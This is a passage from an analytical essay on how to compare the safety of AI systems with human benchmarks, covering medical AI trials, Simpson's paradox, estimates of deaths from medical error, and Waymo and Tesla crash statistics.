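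A regulator deciding whether to license a system has reason to compare it with a stricter benchmark, a competent professional. Medical boards don't license a new doctor on the grounds that some practising doctors are worse. A system could fail this test even though adopting it now would save lives, and the regulator would then have to decide whether meeting the professional standard or saving those lives matters more.

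For a person deciding whether to use a chatbot, the right benchmark is what they would otherwise do, which might be seeing a doctor, searching the web or waiting and hoping. Comparing the chatbot with a good specialist is of little use to a patient who will never see one. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in OECD countries.

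However, many poor patients would otherwise get bad care rather than no care. Agweyu and colleagues also cite an estimate that, in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions are among people who had already reached the health system.

### Per user, per conversation, per decision or per hour

The denominator matters as much as the benchmark. Mengesha and colleagues allow the units in their monitoring questions to be people, systems, pieces of content, conversations or deployments, so one kind of harm can lead to several valid questions. They see this as an advantage because the analyst has to state which unit they chose.

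The choice can reverse the result. Imagine a health chatbot and a telephone line staffed by nurses. In one year:

- The chatbot has 1 million users, who each have 20 conversations of 4 minutes. One conversation in 50 concerns a problem that might be urgent. Bad advice seriously harms 200 people.
- The nurses have 200,000 callers, who make 300,000 calls of 12 minutes. Half the calls concern a problem that might be urgent. Bad advice seriously harms 30 people.

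| Serious harms per 100,000 | Chatbot | Nurses | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 20 | 15 | Nurses |
| Conversations | 1 | 10 | Chatbot |
| Hours of conversation | 15 | 50 | Chatbot |
| Decisions about possibly urgent problems | 50 | 20 | Nurses |

The chatbot looks ten times safer per conversation, mostly because people ask it about trivial things, such as which vitamins to buy, that offer little opportunity for harm. The last row comes closest to comparing the two on the same task, so it is the best guide for someone with chest pain. The first row is more useful to a health ministry that wants to know how many of its users each service harms. The hourly rate is a poor measure here because a nurse who spoke half as fast would halve her rate without giving safer advice.

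The last row is also the hardest to fill in, because it requires a count of the occasions on which something could have gone wrong and didn't. In *Are autonomous cars really safer than human drivers?*, Hancock notes that researchers would need to know how many collisions were possible to judge how good a driver is at avoiding them, but people quickly forget non-events, if they notice them at all. Analysts therefore tend to use whatever someone has already counted, such as users or miles.

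### When the totals mislead

Even with a sensible benchmark and denominator, a comparison can go wrong if the AI system and the humans handle different cases. Suppose a clinic sends most of its easy cases to an AI system and most of its hard ones to doctors, with these error rates:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 18 of 900 (2%) | 12 of 100 (12%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
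| Doctors | 2 of 200 (1%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) |

The AI system is worse on easy cases and worse on hard cases, yet its overall error rate is much lower. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The reason is that an overall rate is a weighted average:

overall rate = (share of easy cases × rate on easy cases) + (share of hard cases × rate on hard cases)

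The AI system's overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. The doctors' overall rate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%, which is high because 80% of their cases are hard.

The remedy is to compare doctors and the AI system on the same mix of cases. Doctors would be wrong in 1.9% of the AI system's cases, compared with 3% for the AI system itself. The AI system would be wrong in 10% of the doctors' cases, compared with 8.2% for the doctors. A manager who looked only at the totals might give all 2,000 cases to the AI system, expecting about 60 errors. It would make 130, compared with 112 under the present arrangement and 101 if doctors took every case.

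The problem should be common, because clinics and companies have good reasons to try new systems on simple cases first, and many systems pass difficult cases to a human. Grouping cases by difficulty helps, but only if each case is assigned to a group before anyone handles it. If the clinic labelled a case "hard" whenever the patient came back within a week, the label would partly depend on the treatment, since bad treatment can itself bring a patient back. Some easy cases that the AI system handled badly would then be counted as hard, and its errors would seem more excusable than they were.

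### How many people medical error kills

In medicine the best-known human benchmark is the claim that medical error kills about 250,000 Americans a year, which would make it the third most common cause of death in the country. It is a tempting figure to put next to a handful of deaths linked to medical AI. The claim comes from Makary and Daniel (2016), in *Medical error*, an analysis in the BMJ that collected no new data. They took four earlier estimates of the share of hospital admissions that end in a preventable death from medical care, averaged them, and applied the average to all US admissions in 2013:

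(0.71% + 0.62% + 1.13% + 0.38%) / 4 = 0.71%

0.71% × 35,416,020 admissions = 251,454 deaths

Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2016), in *Estimating deaths due to medical error*, found several faults in this calculation. Three of the four estimates rest on only 9, 12 and 14 deaths. Those three come from studies of how often medical care harms patients, which had no stated method for judging whether the harm caused a later death. For example, a patient dying of sepsis might be given an antibiotic despite a known allergy and develop a rash. That is a preventable error, but if he dies of organ failure a week after the doctors change the drug, the error probably didn't kill him.

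The fourth estimate, by the hospital-ratings company HealthGrades, implied that more than half of all deaths in US hospitals were preventable. Patients who pick up infections in hospital tend to be sicker already, so many of them die of something other than the infection. Makary and Daniel also applied rates from mostly elderly patients to all patients. Childbirth is the most common reason for a US hospital admission, and very few newborns or mothers have an elderly patient's risk of dying.

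A more direct method is to have doctors review the records of patients who died and judge whether each death was avoidable. In the largest such study that Shojania and Dixon-Woods cite, reviewers judged 3.6% of deaths to have been at least 50% likely to be avoidable. With roughly 700,000 hospital deaths a year, that is about 25,000 deaths a year. Rodwin and colleagues (2020), in *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients*, pooled eight studies covering 12,503 deaths and got 3.1%, or about 22,000 deaths a year. Only about 7,150 of those 22,000 patients would otherwise have been expected to live more than three months.

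The lower figures have weaknesses too. *Estimates of preventable hospital deaths are too high, new study shows* (Medical Xpress, 2020) notes that the pooled studies came from Canada and Europe, so the US number is again an extrapolation. Record reviews also tend to miss wrong diagnoses, since US hospitals perform few autopsies. Shojania has estimated elsewhere that about 5% of US hospital deaths involved a missed diagnosis that might have changed the outcome. Reviewers' estimates also vary, and *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017) cites a range from 6% to 27% of hospital deaths. Still, direct reviews at least assess whether each death was preventable, and 250,000 is very probably several times too high.

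The error would carry over into any comparison with AI. An AI system that caused one death per 500 admissions would look about three and a half times safer than the human benchmark on Makary and Daniel's figure, and about three times more dangerous on Rodwin and colleagues'. So the human figure needs the same test of causation as the AI figure.

Deaths are only part of the harm. According to *First, Do No Harm (Gone Wrong)*, a meta-analysis of 70 studies with 337,025 patients found preventable harm in 6% of patients, and 12% of that harm was severe or fatal. That is about 0.7% of patients, almost exactly the rate that Makary and Daniel gave for deaths alone. (The article nevertheless repeats their claim about the third leading cause of death.)

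### AI systems and doctors on the same cases

Studies that give AI systems and doctors the same cases avoid most of these problems. The most thorough is the NOHARM benchmark, which Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues introduced in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) and have since extended with newer models and a trial with doctors. Its 100 cases come from real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, with details altered to protect patients. Each case has a list of actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, and the lists contain 4,249 actions in total. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated each action on a nine-point scale. The scale covers harm from taking inappropriate actions and from failing to take necessary ones, with severity levels based on World Health Organization definitions. An error counts as severe only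 if all three raters agreed.

Among the 24 main AI systems, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Even the worst system did better than a plan to do nothing, which would have had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Wu and colleagues use this result to ask "compared with what?", which is a fair question where specialists are scarce. But the patients in these cases had a doctor who had already written to a specialist, so doing nothing was not their real alternative.

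The trial involved 101 US doctors in general practice areas such as family and emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Plans gained points for necessary actions and lost points for harmful ones, with severe errors weighted 24 times as heavily as mild ones. Doctors scored better with AI than without it, but worse than many AI systems working alone. When they used AI, they exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages on average and often left out good suggestions. If they had adopted everything GPT-5.4 suggested, they would have scored higher than their own plans did and higher than GPT-5.4 did as they had used it.

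For a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI assistant, the relevant result is how much better doctors did with AI than without it, and that result is encouraging. It is much weaker evidence for replacing doctors, because someone had already examined the patient and written up the case, and the researchers added missing details where necessary. The grading also favours long, complete answers. A busy doctor may not write down an obvious follow-up appointment, and the software that graded the plans would often count that as an omission. The study could show AI systems outperforming only generalists, because the cases were ones that a generalist had found difficult enough to refer, and specialists wrote the answer key.

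*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) also compares AI models with doctors, but it measures harm separately from unnecessary escalation, such as telling someone with a cold to visit a clinic. Most models were about as accurate as doctors on the basic cases. Doctors had low rates of both kinds of error, while the models varied, and several recommended self-care much less often than doctors did. A study that measured only missed emergencies could make such a model look very safe, because a model that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency.

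Other studies have no human benchmark. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors assessed 888 answers by four chatbots to 222 patient questions and found between 5% and 13% unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Those rates justify caution, but nobody gave the same questions to doctors or looked at what patients would have found on a search engine, so the study can't show whether the chatbots made anyone worse off. The models are also old by now.

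Collaboration between clinicians and AI can create errors as well as prevent them. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 21 versions of eight AI models 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, along with notes from a simulated colleague. The models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often than without the notes when the notes included it among other diagnoses, and 5.4 points less often when the notes left it out.

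The misleading notes also recommended harmful next steps, which doctors had sorted by severity. On average, the models repeated 32% of the steps that could have led to death. The older GPT-4o repeated 78%, and Gemini 3 Pro on a high reasoning setting repeated 11%. Keeping only the steps that a model repeated in more than half of 20 attempts cut the average to 5%. A doctor who asks an AI model for a second opinion could therefore get their own mistake back as what looks like independent advice. The study can't show how often this happens, because the researchers wrote the misleading notes on purpose.

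### From test cases to patients

All of these studies measure potential harm. Wu and colleagues warn that their scores are not rates of real events. In practice, a pharmacist may catch the wrong dose, the patient may ignore the advice, or the illness may pass by itself.

The best evidence from practice is a trial that Agweyu and colleagues ran in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (health workers with a three-year diploma) to use the clinics' records system with or without an AI assistant that commented on their decisions. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

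On these totals, the AI group did slightly worse. But after adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, and the estimates favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics. This looks like Simpson's paradox. Some clinics made up a much larger share of one group than of the other. One supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but under 9% of the others. If patients at such clinics were more likely to have treatment fail with or without AI, they would have raised the AI group's overall failure rate. Neither result is conclusive. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted figure runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher.

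The assistant improved the clinical officers' notes, and reviewers rated their diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. When experts checked 1,000 of the assistant's most serious warnings, they judged 4.2% to be at least somewhat unsafe. The officers fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of the 1,000 cases, and the experts thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. So good advice may not have reached many of the patients.

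Six patients in the trial died, and reviewers linked none of the deaths to the AI assistant, but the trial was far too small to rule out rare, serious harm. By one calculation, detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would require more than 100,000 patients. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) still describes the effects of such systems on patients as uncertain.

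### How reliable people are per opportunity

*Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people are very reliable at dangerous tasks, though lists of human errors can give the opposite impression. In the United States, there is about one road death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, one decision in 10 billion is fatal. Similar estimates give one fatal error per billion opportunities for airline pilots and one accidental death per 20 million rounds of ammunition. The best text-generating models the post mentions failed about three times in 100,000, so humans seemed several hundred thousand times more reliable.

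The comparison depends almost entirely on what counts as an opportunity. A reader replied that drivers don't make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, because they can correct most mistakes with another decision. If a dangerous moment occurs only once every 100 miles, the same drivers have one death per million opportunities instead of one per 10 billion. Another reader pointed out that the ammunition figure leaves out murders and suicides. Others gave some of the credit for the low rate of driving deaths to the engineers who designed roads and cars to reduce the harm from human mistakes.

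Dividing each mile into more decisions doesn't bias the comparison if the analyst does it for both sides. A driverless car that is twice as safe per mile as a human driver is also twice as safe per decision if both face the same number of decisions per mile. The post's comparison is uneven because the human figure includes only mistakes that killed someone, while the AI figure includes every failure, even those that hurt nobody. A fair comparison would count either all mistakes or only deaths for both humans and AI.

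In medicine, the rate of fatal errors can be far lower than the error rate a benchmark records. Rodwin and colleagues estimate that about one in 1,600 US hospital admissions ends in a preventable death. If each admission involves 200 decisions, that is one fatal error per 320,000 decisions. Yet doctors regularly make mistakes when they write plans for test cases, and a benchmark records those mistakes.

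The post is right that very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate, a problem most benchmarks don't account for. If an AI system completes 100 test cases without a fatal error, its true fatal error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in 1,600, testers would need about 4,800 cases in a row without a fatal error.

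## Driving, the best-measured comparison

The trials of medical AI had too few patients to measure rare harms. Driverless cars have now covered hundreds of millions of miles, which is enough to compare their rate of serious crashes with that of human drivers, but not yet their rate of deaths. Nearly all of the evidence concerns Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail for outsiders to calculate a crash rate. It opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and now operates in more than ten US cities.

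### How Waymo builds the comparison

On its safety data page, Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in five areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The calculation has six steps:

1. *Count Waymo's crashes.* Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. Waymo takes its crashes from these reports, whoever was at fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car and those in which its car was legally parked, because police data don't count such vehicles either.
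2. *Count Waymo's miles.* Only miles without a human driver in the car count.
3. *Find the human crashes and miles.* These come from police reports and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties.
4. *Remove freeways.* Waymo has driven few freeway miles, so it excludes freeway driving from the human data.
5. *Reweight by location.* Waymo gives each part of a city the same weight in the human rate as it has in Waymo's own mileage.
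6. *Correct for unreported crashes.* NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

Reweighting can make a large difference. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their citywide average is 1.6. A taxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown would average 3.4 if it were as safe as the human drivers in each area, so without reweighting it would look about twice as dangerous.

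The raw number of crash reports is a poor guide to risk. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, but that the rate per mile fell and most crashes were minor. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, whereas drivers usually have to tell the police only about injuries or damage above a threshold, often $1,000. Even now, according to the company's page, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

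Raw crash reports can be very misleading. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found 372 reported crashes of driverless Waymo cars on public roads in about 50 million miles. That is 7.4 per million miles, compared with 4.1 police-reported crashes per million for human drivers. But the researchers judged that a reasonable person might have reported only 64 of the 372 to the police, which lowers Waymo's rate to 1.3.

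### Crashes and crashed vehicles

Crash rates for human and AI drivers also have to use the same unit. In 2022, US police recorded 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles.

If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each of them has had one crash in 100 miles. A driverless car that travels 100 miles and then collides with someone else's car has the same record as either driver. If an analyst compares it with the combined figure of one crash per 200 miles, it looks twice as dangerous as they are.

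Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers. Agencies usually publish the number of crashes, so it is easy to use that for the human rate by mistake. This would give a rate of 1.9 instead of 3.3, understating it by more than 40%.

### The results through June 2026

In September, Waymo released figures covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. These appeared to be its latest as of late November.

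| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Expected at the human rate | Observed | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer (79–85%) |

Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, a reduction of 94.82%. The expected count is therefore 55 / 0.9482 ≈ 58, and the observed count is 3.

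The intervals treat the human rates as exact and Waymo's crashes as a Poisson count, the standard model for rare, independent events. If 3 crashes occurred, the long-run average for the same distance could plausibly be from 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing by the 58 crashes expected at the human rate gives between 1% and 15% of that rate.

Nearly all the statistical uncertainty in comparing Waymo with human drivers comes from Waymo's small number of crashes, and it would hardly change if the human data covered a hundred times as many miles. So the difference between Waymo's tiny mileage and the three trillion miles that Americans drive each year isn't a good objection to the comparison, though critics sometimes raise it and Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) repeats it.

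Errors in the human benchmark are a more serious concern because the intervals don't account for them. If the true human rate of serious crashes were half of Waymo's estimate, the expected number of crashes would be 29, and Waymo's 3 would still be 90% fewer. Removing the correction for unreported crashes would only lower the reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 74%.

The count of three could be too low, however. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three of those unknown cases were serious, the total would double and the difference would fall to 90%.

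Waymo is less careful in its publicity than on its data page. In a post of 24 September, Waymo (2026) called the data "unequivocal" and claimed that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That number is the estimated reduction in injury crashes, and Waymo assumes in a footnote that each avoided crash would have injured at least one person. The 841 crashes are inferred rather than observed, and about 330 of them depend on the correction for unreported crashes.

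The results have been stable as the mileage has grown. The reduction in serious crashes was 92% at about 170 million miles and 94% at 220 million, while the reduction in injury crashes was 82% both times. Each release includes all the earlier miles, though, so this is weaker evidence than separate studies would be.

### Why deaths are harder to compare

The United States had about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, according to NHTSA. At that rate, we would expect 3.3 deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have a 4% chance of covering that distance without a death, so a record of no deaths would be only just convincing evidence that a fleet was safer.

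This is an application of the *rule of three*: if an event hasn't happened in *n* opportunities, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*. The same rule gave the 3% limit for an AI system with no fatal errors in 100 test cases. It follows from the Poisson model, in which the probability of seeing no events is

P(no events) = e^(−rate × n)

Setting this to 5% gives rate × *n* = 3.0.

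Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that their death rate was no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would require roughly 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take about 8.8 billion miles. At 4 million miles a week, a pace Waymo said in June 2026 that it was exceeding, driving that far would take 42 years.

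Waymo has now driven almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that distance is enough only if nobody has died. With two deaths, a fleet would need about 525 million miles to show that its death rate was below 1.2 per 100 million miles.

Deaths per mile also measure something different from vehicles in fatal crashes per mile. If two human-driven cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts one death against the miles of both cars. If one of the cars is a Waymo, an analyst who attributes the whole death to Waymo leaves out the other car's miles. Counting vehicles in fatal crashes for both Waymo and human drivers is fairer. Teoh and colleagues' data include 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles outside freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about 6 Waymo cars would have been in fatal crashes, rather than the 3.3 suggested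 by the death rate.

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths. It points instead to simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software replaced a human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but simulating past human crashes can't reveal new kinds of crashes that the software might cause.

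### The deaths so far

At least three people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars:

- In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo. A person in another vehicle died, and police arrested the speeding driver.
- In September 2025, a motorcyclist in the Phoenix area ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where an oncoming car hit him and fled. The Arizona news report *Data* takes this account from the federal crash data, which companies supply.
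- In August 2026, a car hit a man in Dallas and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

No authority appears to have found Waymo at fault in any of these crashes. The San Francisco crash is much like the hypothetical one in which a lorry hit a shuttle at a red light, so an analyst could exclude it, as long as they apply the same test to human drivers' crashes.

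The Dallas death falls outside the period and cities covered by Waymo's figures. The other two crashes fall within them and are probably among the three serious crashes. If they were the only fatal crashes, Waymo had 2 where about 6 were expected. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have 2 or fewer about 6% of the time, so the evidence suggests, but doesn't establish, that Waymo's rate of fatal crashes is lower than that of human drivers.

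### What outside researchers found

Waymo produced its own results, which is the most obvious objection to them. But it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. NHTSA can also punish a company for hiding a crash. It took action against Cruise, a rival firm, for failing to report fully how one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Still, companies can withhold important details, as Cruise did, and nobody requires Waymo to publish its mileage.

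Teoh and colleagues did their own analysis, using federal reports for 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and read the description of every crash. To be cautious, they also included crashes in which someone might have called the police. Per mile, Waymo had 68% fewer reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

The second figure is almost the same as Waymo's 82%, although the underlying rates differ a lot. Teoh and colleagues put the injury rate per million miles at 1.49 for human drivers and 0.28 for Waymo's cars, while Waymo put them at 3.77 and 0.67. Teoh and colleagues counted only injuries in crashes that people would probably report, which lowers both rates by a similar proportion and so barely changes the ratio.

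The two analyses agree less about San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer reportable crashes there. Waymo puts the human injury rate at 6.71 per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 reported by Teoh and colleagues. Unreported crashes account for part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from the choice of area, since Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where it drives. This is the reference class problem again, and Waymo's choice seems closer to the right one for judging its cars.

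San Francisco matters because it accounts for about 33 of the 58 serious crashes expected at the human rate. If Waymo's benchmark there were 3.6 times too high, roughly the gap that remains after undoing the correction for unreported crashes, the overall reduction in serious crashes would still be about 91%.

This study isn't wholly independent either. It relies on Waymo's mileage figures, and two of its authors had co-written a checklist for such comparisons with Waymo employees. It also had not yet been peer-reviewed when IIHS published it in July 2026.

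*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The study found nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, which were 88% and 92% fewer than for human-driven vehicles in the same areas. Because there were only two injury claims where about 25 were expected, the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%.

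The reinsurance company Swiss Re did that study with Waymo, and NBC Bay Area describes the two as partners. Insurers have a financial reason to measure claims accurately, but the study should count as company research with an informed partner rather than an outside check. Claims also measure who has to pay, and Waymo's head of risk and insurance, Tilia Gode, called them "not a perfect metric" because insurers pay claims for reasons other than responsibility.

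*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids using Waymo's mileage by comparing the mix of crash types among automated vehicles from all companies with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of automated vehicles' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the share was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. In rear-end crashes, automated vehicles hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit, compared with a one-to-one ratio for human drivers.

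These results can't show whether automated cars crash less often, since a fleet could have a favourable mix and still crash constantly. They do fit Waymo's own data, in which the largest reductions in injury crashes are 97% for single-vehicle crashes and 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections. (One might suspect that Waymo's cars invite rear-end crashes by braking suddenly, but Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers hit them from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars, with an interval from 65% less to 3% more.)

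Jang also found a problem with relying on companies' descriptions of their own crashes. In 26 crashes, separate data on where the vehicles touched indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. When Jang used a language model to classify the companies' descriptions, its classification matched the contact data in only 7 of those crashes, apparently because it reflected the company's framing. Jang therefore used the contact data for his result on rear-end crashes.

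### Whom the cars are compared with

Some critics say Waymo should have to beat a sober, attentive driver, not an average that includes drunk and distracted ones. The average is the right benchmark for deciding whether Waymo reduces a city's crashes, as it was for the hospital adopting an AI system, but beating it doesn't show that Waymo drives as well as a good driver. Teoh and colleagues make this point too, and warn that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a car "safe".

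Nobody has measured the crash rate for attentive drivers directly, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But if removing all impaired, distracted and reckless driving halved the human rate, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower for injury crashes and about 90% lower for serious ones.

Others point out that the human-driven fleet includes many old cars, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. The Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Waymo also notes that emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes. That would explain a reduction of around 12%, which is much smaller than the 82% reduction in question.

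The five areas get little snow, so neither the Waymo data nor the human benchmark includes much of it. The comparison can still be correct for those areas, but it can't show how Waymo would do in a Minneapolis winter. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, although driving is more dangerous late at night. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If this is because Waymo does more of its driving at night, the missing adjustment makes Waymo look worse than it should.

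The figures say nothing about freeways, where speeds are higher. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026, citing problems around construction sites.

Waymo's cars can also request information from remote staff when they encounter something unusual, so the crash rate measures the cars and staff together. A city needs to know that combined rate before it allows the service, but the software might drive less safely alone than the rate suggests.

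Software updates are a subtler problem. Jang observes in his paper on insurance pricing that human drivers as a group change slowly, while every software release changes the risk at once. The 271 million miles were driven on many software versions, and about 51 million of those miles were driven in the last three months. A faulty update could make every car in the fleet more dangerous overnight, and the increase would take months to show up in the long-run average.

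### Empty cars and extra miles

Driverless cars often travel with nobody inside, which lowers the number of people who can get hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered reportable, 31 involved an empty car. Only 19% of those 31 crashes involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 45% of the crashes with someone in the car. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash injures someone.

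Empty cars do not explain most of the lower injury rate per mile. If all 64 crashes had led to injury as often as those of the occupied cars, the reduction would have been roughly 74% instead of 81%. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's reduction in crashes that deploy an airbag is just as large as its reduction in injuries.

Empty miles matter more when estimating added harm. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If passengers would otherwise have driven their own cars the same distance, Waymo now drives about two miles for each mile it replaces. The reduction in injury crashes is then 64% instead of 82%. (Human taxi drivers also cover many empty miles, so the reduction is larger for passengers who would have taken a taxi.)

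Waymo argues that its service could increase crashes overall only if it raised total traffic by more than 80%. That calculation is wrong because the threshold depends on how its passengers would otherwise have traveled. If they would have driven, Waymo would need to drive more than five miles for every mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. If they would have taken a train, almost any driving by Waymo would add some crashes.

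### A collision with a modelled human

A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows how hard it is to choose a counterfactual for a single crash. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. According to the company's computer model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

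If the model is right, the car reacted much better than a good driver, since an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. But the model assumes that the human driver would have been travelling at the Waymo's speed when the child appeared. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child, And Now The NHTSA* suggests that a human driver might have been more cautious, knowing that children behave unpredictably near a school. A driver who had already slowed to 10 mph might have stopped in time, even with slower reactions.

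Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck* reports that NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough, including whether it responded properly to the crossing guard and the parked vehicles. Waymo's overall crash rate covers entire journeys, so it reflects caution as well as braking. A driver who approaches schools too fast will eventually have more crashes, even if they brake quickly.

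### Tesla's unlike miles

Tesla's own figures look even more impressive. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot, compared with about one per 702,000 miles for US drivers in general. That would make driving with Autopilot about nine times as safe.

However, drivers have mostly used Autopilot on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose both Autopilot and ordinary drivers have 0.5 crashes per million miles on freeways and 2 on other roads. If 95% of Autopilot miles but only 25% of ordinary miles are on freeways, Autopilot has 0.58 crashes per million miles overall and ordinary drivers have 1.63. Autopilot then looks almost three times as safe, even though it is no safer on either type of road.

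The two figures also cover different crashes. Tesla counts mainly those severe enough to set off an airbag or similar restraint, while the national figure includes many milder police-reported crashes. Teslas are also newer than the average car. Tesla does count a crash if Autopilot was on within five seconds before impact, so a crash still counts if the driver switches it off at the last moment.

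The most important difference is the human behind the wheel. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that partial automation requires a driver who stays alert and can take over at any time. If a Tesla driver grabs the wheel to avoid a cyclist, the trip still counts as crash-free in Autopilot's record. Autopilot's crash rate therefore reflects the combined performance of driver and software, and can't show how the car would do alone. To measure Autopilot's benefit, researchers would have to compare similar drivers in similar Teslas on the same roads, with and without Autopilot.

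### Where the 94% figure comes from

Supporters of driverless cars have often claimed that human error causes 94% of crashes, which suggests that removing the driver would prevent nearly all of them. The number comes from a short NHTSA report of 2015 about 5,470 crashes that investigators had examined between 2005 and 2007. They assigned the "critical reason" to the driver in 94% of cases. (It has nothing to do with the 94% reduction in serious crashes that Waymo reported in June 2026.)

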